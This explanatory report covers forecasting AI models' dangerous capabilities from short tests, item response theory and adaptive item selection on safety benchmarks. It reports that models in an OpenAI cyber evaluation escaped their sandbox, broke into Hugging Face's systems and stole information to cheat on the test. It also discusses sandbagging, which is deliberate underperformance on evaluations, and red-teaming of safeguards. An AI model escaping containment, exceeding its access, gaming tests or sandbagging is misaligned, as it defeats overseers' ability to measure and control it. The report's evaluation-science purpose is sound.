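# Predicting an AI model's dangerous capabilities from a few tests and internal signals

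## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures, and why a shorter one is wanted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could enable severe harm. Developers and governments are most concerned about models' ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, and work for long stretches without human supervision. Companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, and sometimes during training. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. The results inform decisions about safeguards, security and release.

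A full suite of such tests is slow to run, and parts of it are very expensive. Researchers therefore ask whether a model's results on a few well-chosen test items, each a single question or task with a scored response, could predict its results on the rest. Some hope to improve the prediction by also using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. How well this can work depends partly on what the full evaluation measures.

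### What evaluators test for

Testing focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it.

In biology and chemistry, thresholds usually describe how much a model would add to the abilities of a certain kind of person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

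Cyber tests come closer to the real activity, since attacking a simulated network is much like attacking a real one. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two such simulations, or "cyber ranges": a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

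Evaluators mostly test autonomy with software and research tasks. SWE-bench contains real software bugs for a model to fix, and RE-Bench contains seven research-engineering problems, each with an eight-hour limit.

These scores don't measure harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't give anyone centrifuges. The same score can therefore mean very different things for a novice, a trained virologist and a state laboratory.

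### Four formats and what they cost

The cheapest format is the question set, a benchmark of fixed items with a common scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and the test-taker must pick out every correct statement. Assessments that rely mostly on automated benchmarks take days, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Most of the money goes to writing the questions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Question sets used to give easy reassurance because models did worse than experts, but in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

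In an agent task, the model works with tools over many steps and the evaluator scores the outcome. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs. That averages under $2 a run, but costs vary widely. PaperBench, in which a model must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. Running it eight times to measure the model's consistency would cost more than $75,000.

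Cyber tasks fall in between on cost. With a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. It also found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one doubling adds five points, a gain of twenty points takes sixteen times the tokens. An agent's score therefore depends on its token budget, and a low score may only mean that the budget was too small.

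In red-teaming, experts act as attackers, try to get dangerous help from the model, and judge how good that help is. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model removes an obstacle that experts think stands between an actor and severe harm. These assessments combine benchmarks with red-teaming and sometimes controlled trials, and they take from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of Anthropic's CB-2 judgment depended on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises stop once harmful content appears. Reports of these exercises rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could do using a search engine.

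Human uplift studies make that comparison by having one group attempt a task with the model and another attempt it with the internet alone. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 novices five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Studies done at a computer require less work but still take long compared with a benchmark. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) allowed participants up to 13 hours for the longest task.

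### Why evaluators want something shorter

Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. One round of testing per release is also not always enough, since AISI's higher estimate for Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Running fewer such tests would reduce the chance of an escape.

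At a minimum, evaluators hope to use a quick test to decide when a full evaluation is worth running. Developers already do this with what the Frontier Model Forum calls "leading indicators", which are light benchmark checks run during training to identify models for closer study. In a call for research proposals in early 2025, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy set out the more ambitious aim of predicting important capability levels from simpler evaluations.

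Question sets already took little computation to run, and Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For agent tasks, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each item is a long and variable run. No general method exists for compressing benchmarks that require training a new model.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

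A test score depends on both a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do, such as refusing a request. The model earns a point only if it can give the right answer and does so.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times on each part of Long-Form Virology, a multi-part design task, and scored every refusal as zero. Two of the models refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the group's average. This was one of only two benchmarks in the study on which novices with AI help beat the average model working alone. Someone who saw only the averages might mistake the refusals for a lack of skill in virology. That mistake matters for safety because a determined user may get past a refusal. In the same study, 89.6% of the participants with AI access showed no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards.

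Safeguards outside the model can have the same effect. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. A forecaster who used Fable 5's cyber scores to estimate the underlying model's ability would be measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

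Elicitation means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to get the best performance a model can give. Developers often keep a "low-refusal" version of a model for testing. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match their effort to what a realistic attacker could manage, and to leave a margin because outsiders find better techniques after release. Ordinary users fall well short of a model's best performance. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, and in the laboratory trial 40% of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In a short test, answers from a badly prompted model can at best predict how a badly prompted model will do elsewhere.

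Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A sandbagging model may give plausible wrong answers, which can be harder to spot in a transcript than a refusal. Detecting sandbagging is a separate research problem.

### Short tests and activation probes

The word "probe" has two unrelated uses in this field. Some writers use it for a small set of items or benchmarks that evaluators run in place of a full suite. "Short test" is a clearer name for such a set. Evaluators can score a short test with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate an unobserved ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers.

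An activation probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether the model will answer a question correctly. A probe requires access to those activations, whereas a short test requires only the model's answers.

### Three levels of prediction

A model's score on a full benchmark is the easiest thing to predict from a short test. The model answers 100 items from the benchmark, and the forecaster estimates its score on the whole set. This is easier than other predictions because the items share a format and a subject, and earlier models' answers show how difficult each item is. For MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 14,000 questions, Hugging Face cites a 100-item version with an error of about 2%.

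Predicting scores on a different benchmark is harder. The forecaster has to assume that whatever produced the scores on one benchmark also affects scores on the other. Results from earlier models tested on both benchmarks show how the two scores have correlated. A new model trained on an unusual mix of data, such as one heavy on code, may not follow the pattern.

The hardest case to predict is a hazardous task that no model in the data has attempted, because there are no past responses from which to estimate its difficulty or the abilities it requires. The real task may also be illegal or too dangerous to stage, in which case nobody can check the forecast directly, and evaluators use safe proxy tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first validating a proxy on similar safe tasks. They suggest requiring it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used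 to fit the prediction. That is a low standard for a decision about weapons, and evaluators must still judge whether a proxy that works for safe tasks also works for the dangerous one.

Success at one level does not establish success at the next. The two uplift studies suggest how large the gap can be, although both measured people using models rather than models alone. In one, AI access raised novices' accuracy on question sets and computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the other, a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues chose models partly because those models did well on biology benchmarks. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of participants with AI to complete the core sequence of tasks, against 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, with no significant difference.

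The models may still have helped in the laboratory. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A pooled analysis estimated a benefit on a typical task of about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025. But predicting laboratory success from benchmark scores would have given badly wrong numbers.

Vaccaro and colleagues would put such reasoning on a statistical footing. They define the uplift ratio U as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and suggest estimating it for new models from benchmark scores B₁ to Bₙ:

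U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Evaluators would estimate the weights β from past uplift studies and run new human trials only as spot checks or for models whose forecast crosses a set limit. But a regression on several benchmarks needs far more data than the paper's own review found. The review lists nine public evaluations on harmful tasks, only five of which have a usable ratio, and those five cover four different tasks.

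### How to score a forecast

Researchers use several measures of how good such predictions are:

- Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between forecast and result, regardless of direction.
- Median absolute error is the middle gap when all the gaps stand in order of size, so a few terrible forecasts hardly affect it.
- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large misses extra weight.
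- Rank correlation measures how closely the forecast order of models or tasks matches the true order, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case, such as a task the model solves, gets a higher forecast than a random negative one, with 0.5 equal to guessing.

The choice of error measure can change how accurate a forecasting method appears. If three forecasts miss by 2, 3 and 25 percentage points, the median absolute error is 3 points, the mean is 10 and the root mean squared error is about 14.6. The median would be misleading if the 25-point miss was on the only hazardous task of the three. Rank correlation and AUROC don't detect errors that shift every score equally, so a method that places every model 20 points too low still gets the order right. The hundredfold reductions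 in question sets preserve the order of models, but a danger threshold depends on the level a model has reached.

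## How a latent-ability model turns answers into an ability estimate

Evaluators can use item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, to predict from a short test how an AI model will do on items it hasn't answered. IRT represents the model's unobserved, or latent, ability as a single number, θ (theta). Evaluators estimate θ from the model's answers and what they know about each item, then use it to calculate the model's chance of success on other items.

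### From ability and difficulty to a chance of success

The three most common versions of IRT are all cases of one formula:

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is 0, 0.73 when x is 1 and 0.88 when x is 2. The remaining symbols describe the item:

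- b is the difficulty, the item's position on the same scale as ability.
- a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- c is the guessing floor, the chance of success for a model with very low ability.

The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, sets a to 1 and c to 0 for every item, so P = σ(θ − b) and the probability of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. An AI model succeeds half the time on an item that matches its ability, 73% of the time on an item one unit easier, and 27% of the time on an item one unit harder. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. An extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every item. If the Rasch model holds, evaluators can therefore compare two AI models that took different short tests.

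The two-parameter model, or 2PL, lets discrimination vary between items. For a model one logit above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% if the discrimination, a, is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2. One logit below, the figures are 38% and 12%. The higher an item's discrimination, the better it separates models on either side of its difficulty. The drawback, as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains, is that a logit of ability now changes the odds by a different factor on each item, so the scale no longer has the same unit for all items.

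The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds the guessing floor, c. On a question with four options, c would be about 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty would succeed 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) defines c more broadly, to cover any success that doesn't depend on knowledge. The floor is close to zero on most agent tasks and on tests that require picking out every correct statement, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

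### Two models with the same score

Suppose Model A passes only the two easier items on a four-item test, and Model B passes only the two harder ones.

| Item | Difficulty (b) | Rasch chance of success at θ = 0 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.82 | pass | fail |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.62 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | fail | pass |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.18 | fail | pass |

The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. Under the Rasch model it is the θ at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. At θ = 0 the four chances in the table add up to 2, so both models get an estimate of 0.

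This may look unfair to Model B, which passed the harder items. But Model B also failed the easier ones. The Rasch probability of a whole pattern of answers is

exp(θS − sum of b over the passed items) ÷ product of (1 + exp(θ − b)) over all items

where S is the total number of passes. Model A's pattern is about 55 times as probable as Model B's, and the ratio is the same at every value of θ. Once the total is known, the pattern contains no further information about ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. The Stanford chapter also proves a converse: if success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, the total is sufficient only under the Rasch model. Anyone who treats plain accuracy as a full summary of ability is assuming that the Rasch model holds. Model B's pattern is still odd, and person-fit statistics measure that oddness.

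Under the 2PL, each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a. If a is 0.5 for the two easier items and 1.5 for the two harder ones, Model A has a weighted score of 1 and Model B has a weighted score of 3. Their ability estimates become −0.34 and 1.77.

The higher estimate comes from the items' discrimination, not their difficulty. If the easier items had a discrimination of 1.5 and the harder ones 0.5, Model A would get 0.34 and Model B −1.77. Passing a hard item raises the estimate only slightly if weak models pass it nearly as often as strong ones.

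The choice of version also changes the forecast. For a new item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, the Rasch model gives Models A and B each a 27% chance of passing. The 2PL, with the first set of discriminations, gives Model A 21% and Model B 68%. A real forecast would need far more than four answers, but the arithmetic is the same for longer tests, and errors in the discriminations directly affect the forecast.

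### Estimating items and abilities together

In the example, the item properties were given, but in practice evaluators estimate them from a table of past results, with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) separates the work into two phases. In calibration, evaluators use the responses of many models to estimate the item properties. In testing, they hold those properties fixed and estimate a new model's ability from a few answers.

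During calibration, an item's estimated difficulty depends on the abilities of the models that passed it, and those abilities are estimated from the difficulties of the items. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes an algorithm that solves for both at once. It starts with every ability (θ) and difficulty (b) at zero and calculates the expected result for each model on each item. It then raises θ for any model that passed more items than expected, and lowers b for any item that more models passed than expected. It repeats these steps until the expected and actual totals agree.

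This joint method gives biased estimates of item properties when each model has answered only a few items. A common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, treats the abilities as draws from a bell curve. For each model, the algorithm weights a range of possible abilities by how well each fits the model's answers, then updates the item properties using the weighted average.

After estimating θ for a new model, the forecaster calculates P for every item in the full benchmark, including items the model was not tested on. The average of these probabilities is the predicted score. The same calculation works for items from another benchmark if both sets of items are on the same scale and measure the same ability.

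The zero point of that scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap, and so each prediction, unchanged. In the 2PL the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations gives the same predictions. Software sets both by convention, usually by giving the abilities in the calibration set a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

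A θ of 0 therefore means average among the models the researchers tested. Evaluators can't compare θ values from two calibrations unless the calibrations share items or models. A model at 2 isn't twice as able as a model at 1, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. No value of θ by itself shows that a model is dangerous, so a safety threshold has to refer to predicted success on particular tasks.

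Most calibrations also use priors, which are distributions of plausible values set before anyone looks at the data. Truong and Koyejo list the standard priors as normal distributions centred on zero for ability and difficulty, and a log-normal or gamma distribution for discrimination, to keep it positive. The estimate is then a compromise between the prior and the answers.

A prior prevents infinite ability estimates. If a model passed all four items in the example, maximum likelihood would put its θ at infinity, because every increase in θ makes a perfect score more probable. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a Rasch estimate of 1.15 instead. The prior also pulls estimates towards the average of the calibration set, an effect called shrinkage. Shrinkage matters little after hundreds of answers, but on a short test it makes a model much stronger than its predecessors look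 weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

### Four assumptions behind the forecast

All of this assumes that one ability, or a known number of abilities, explains the answers. When several matter, a multidimensional version of the model replaces aθ with a sum such as a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. A single benchmark can mix abilities. Ai2, which developed the IRT tool BenchMIRT, found this in WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark that combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that models should answer. Results on the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, and results on the harmless ones with general reasoning. If a forecaster fits one ability when two matter, θ blends them in proportions that depend on the mix of items in the short test. A model with strong knowledge of biology but little skill with tools would get a middling θ, so the forecast would be too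 low for question sets and too high for agent tasks.

Another assumption is local independence, which means that among models with the same θ, success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this assumption. The steps of AISI's 32-step corporate network attack also violate it, since a model that never gets into the network can't attempt the later steps. Scoring those steps as 32 separate items would count one failure many times. The forecast may still be right on average, but its error range will be too narrow because the results provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes. Evaluators can check for this by looking for pairs of items whose results remain correlated after accounting for θ.

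IRT also assumes that success becomes more likely as ability rises. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption, because the best models give the right answer and lose the point. Scores on such questions tend to correlate weakly or negatively with scores on the rest of the benchmark. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes a screen that used these correlations to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Human experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions on a benchmark were invalid.

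Refusals can have the same effect on hazardous items. If the more capable models in a calibration set also refuse more often, the estimated link between capability and success will be too weak or even negative. The forecast would then be worst for the most capable models, which matter most. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure, so a curve that only rises is the wrong shape for many propensities.

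Finally, each item must have the same properties for every test-taker. If one developer's models saw some of the questions in training, those questions are easier for those models than for others of equal ability. Their θ estimates are then too high, and so are forecasts of their performance on tasks they haven't seen.

### Thousands of items, few models

Developers of tests for people often calibrate items on thousands of test takers. AI evaluators usually have thousands of items but only a few dozen or a few hundred models. Extra items help to estimate the models' abilities, but how precisely an item's properties can be estimated depends mainly on how many models answered it, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

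In the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at best about 2/√N logits, where N is the number of AI models tested. The error is this small only if every model's ability is known and exactly matches the item's difficulty. In this best case, the standard error is 0.14 logits with 192 models and 0.37 with 29.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits the 2PL to the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. It estimates two properties for each of 1,273 items, or 2,546 in total, from the answers of only 29 models. Larger collections of results exist, but not for hazardous tasks. Truong and Koyejo use results for 4,416 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following.

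Discrimination, a, is the hardest item property to estimate reliably. If every calibration model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. This happens by chance more often when there are fewer calibration models.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes such a failure in a 2PL fitted to 15 models, when at least 200 are usually recommended for a stable fit. The discriminations were restrained, but the algorithm stretched the rest of the scale instead. Abilities ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the calculation never converged. The Rasch model did converge and kept the models in their original order.

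Multidimensional versions need even more data. tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method for shortening benchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports severe misfit in it.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation tools on simulated results, where the true values are known. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions and used item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item properties and rankings when the set of models was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real sets of models often have both problems, since they can be small and their abilities can be skewed or clustered in groups.

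The usual remedy is a prior on discrimination. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses one with about 95% of its weight between 0.38 and 2.7. The prior stops items that separate the models perfectly from dominating the choice of test questions.

Another remedy is to score each question by the AI model's probability of answering correctly, instead of marking a single answer right or wrong. An evaluator can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, or sometimes read the probability of each answer option directly. Repeated asking doesn't work in human testing because people remember the question. A success rate of 60% contains more information than a single pass. In simulations with 100 items, Truong and colleagues found that calibration with such probabilities worked with as few as two test-takers and needed 30 to 60 times fewer than calibration with right and wrong answers.

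That result is a best case. The simulated answers came from the same kind of formula that the researchers fitted, and the simulated probabilities had a standard error of only one percentage point. Reaching that precision takes about 2,500 attempts at an item that a model passes half the time. AISI paid about $10 for an average cyber run, and at that price a single item would cost about $25,000 per model, so the method suits multiple-choice questions much better than agent tasks.

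### Fitting the 2PL to eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), including two AISI researchers, report what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They collected responses on eight benchmarks from up to 192 chat models, ranging from about one billion to about one trillion parameters. Each model answered each available item once, with output randomness set to zero. The researchers then removed items on which all the models got the same result, which left 5,067 items.

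A "correct" answer in this study usually means a safe one. On five benchmarks of harmful requests, including AdvBench and HarmBench, a model generally passes by refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, a model passes by answering. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers, and Health-ORSC tests how models handle harm in health contexts. The team used the results to build short tests and to audit models for sandbagging, both of which depend on the fitted item properties.

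The researchers chose the 2PL over the Rasch model because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. The researchers also compared versions of the model using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters. Adding a guessing floor improved AIC only on HarmBench. The researchers suggest that a lenient judge on that benchmark may pass some answers whatever the model's ability, which would act like a floor.

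The case for the 2PL over the Rasch model is less clear than those tests suggest. BIC favoured the Rasch model on seven of the eight benchmarks. With about 170 models, its penalty for each extra parameter is more than twice AIC's. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the result to this penalty and point to the wide spread of discriminations in support of the 2PL. Items probably do differ in discrimination, but 170 models are too few to estimate each item's discrimination well.

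A split-half check showed that the individual values can be unreliable. The team randomly divided the models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then measured how much of that discrimination those items kept in the second half, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
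|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent quality of the best items was noise. Picking the items with the highest estimates favors those whose estimates are too high by chance, and these errors don't recur in a new set of models. The priors helped a great deal, although the retention percentages overstate how much. A prior strong enough to force all discriminations to the same value would produce 100% retention but no information about which items are best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so this pull toward a common value accounts for only part of the gain. Even with priors, the best items lost between a quarter and a third of their apparent discrimination.

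### Whether one ability explains the results

To find out how many abilities the benchmarks measure, the researchers estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. The 134 models with complete scores gave a table of 134 rows and eight columns. The researchers then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that can reproduce the correlations between the columns.

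One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three 77%. The team called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more on HarmBench also refused more on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. These models did worse on OR-Bench-Hard because they also refused harmless requests. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness.

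The number of factors may not be three. One common test indicated two, and the error measure on which one factor did badly never reached the usual standard for a close fit. When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT to the individual items, BIC was best with two abilities, but predictions for models left out of the fit improved sharply up to three. They firmly conclude that there are at least two abilities. A single "safety ability" would therefore give poor forecasts across these eight benchmarks.

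These factors mainly describe propensities. A model's θ on HarmBench rises when it refuses more, whether or not it could have given useful help with the request. If a developer trained the model to refuse less, its refusal strictness would fall sharply, while its knowledge of pathogens or software flaws could stay the same. The 47% and 77% figures are therefore not evidence for or against a single dangerous capability behind biology, cyber and autonomy tasks. To test for one, researchers would need results from many models on the hazardous tasks themselves, with refusals removed or scored separately.

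## Choosing a few test items adaptively

Once evaluators have calibrated a set of items, known as an item bank, they can choose which items to give a new model. They learn very little from an item that the model is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. An adaptive test avoids such items by choosing each item based on the model's answers so far. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and treats choosing the next item and deciding when to stop as separate problems. Evaluators can use either technique without the other.

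### How much one item contributes

Fisher information measures how much an item should sharpen the ability estimate. Under the 2PL, the formula is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5, which happens when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability. For a model at θ = 0, four items compare as follows:

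| Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance of passing | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information. But when items are much too hard, a less discriminating one is slightly more useful. *CalibratedRubric* explains that a 2PL item's information, added up over the whole ability scale, equals its discrimination, *a*. A highly discriminating item has more information in total but concentrates it in a narrow range of abilities. Scoring an item on several levels instead of pass or fail can increase the total, which might help with agent tasks that allow partial credit.

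If the answers are independent once ability is taken into account, the information from different items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so halving the standard error takes four times as much information. Ten items like the one in the top row have a total of 10, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. Ten items with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 have a total of 2.5, which gives 0.63.

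### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats a short cycle. In this example, every item has a discrimination of 2, and the prior for ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. **Start with an estimate.** Before any answers, the estimate is 0, the average for the calibration set.
2. **Choose an item.** The software calculates the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate and picks the highest. At θ = 0 that is an item with difficulty 0.
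3. **Score the response.** Suppose the model passes.
4. **Update the estimate.** The most probable ability, given the prior and the answer, rises to 0.52. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.75.
5. **Check the stopping rule.** The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error reaches a target. Otherwise the cycle returns to step 2.

The next item would have a difficulty near 0.5. If the model fails it, the estimate drops to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59. Early estimates change a lot, so the first few items are often poorly matched to the model's real ability. If every item were well matched, reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 11 items, and reaching 0.1 would take about 99.

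*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* introduces ATLAS, which follows this cycle with the 3PL model. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that models don't all get the same few questions. It stops when the standard error falls to the target, but always gives between 30 and 500 items.

For HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the researchers calibrated the items on 3,467 models and tried ATLAS on 386 others. With a target of 0.1, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

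The difference in accuracy is smaller when measured in benchmark scores. ATLAS's predictions of the full HellaSwag score missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for predictions from 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, the error was 2.3 points with 48 adaptive items and 2.1 with 100 random items. ATLAS therefore predicted scores on these benchmarks about as accurately as 100 random items did, with fewer than half as many items.

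### Savings on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested short versions of their eight safety benchmarks on models they had left out of the calibration. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and predicted full scores for the rest. They compared each short test with 100 random item sets of the same size, using the same type of regression to predict full scores from all of them.

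About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. That is 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks contain. With 25 items, the error was 4–21% lower. With 50, random items matched or beat adaptively chosen ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive testing predicted a combined score for all eight more accurately than random selection did. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower, and random selection needed about 55 items to match it. Past 100 items, there was no clear difference between the two.

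Changing the definition of the combined score helped more than any item-selection method. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two partly cancel out in a plain average. Reversing that benchmark's score before averaging raised the rank correlation between the score on 25 random items and the full result from 0.65 to 0.82.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* shortens six safety benchmarks with the adaptive method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which always picks the most informative item. It holds out ten models at a time and measures the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark.

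| Benchmark | Total items | Adaptive items needed for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation for as many random items | Largest test on which adaptive selection led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 | 260 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 9 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) | 68 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 63 |
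| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 234 |

The results vary too much to support a general claim about how many items adaptive selection saves. It needed only six items on AIR-Bench, but on SafetyBench it never reached 0.90, which random selection reached with about 556 items. The two studies also differ on HarmBench, where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection was clearly better at predicting scores with ten items. The six-benchmark study compared only rankings and had about half as many models for calibration.

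WMDP is the most relevant of the six because it tests hazardous knowledge directly. With 78 questions, adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90 and random selection reached 0.86. With 234 questions, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.91, and with more questions the lead disappeared. Ten of the 29 models were held out, which left only 19 for calibration. A lead of 0.04 on so few models is weak evidence that adaptive selection helps with hazardous biology.

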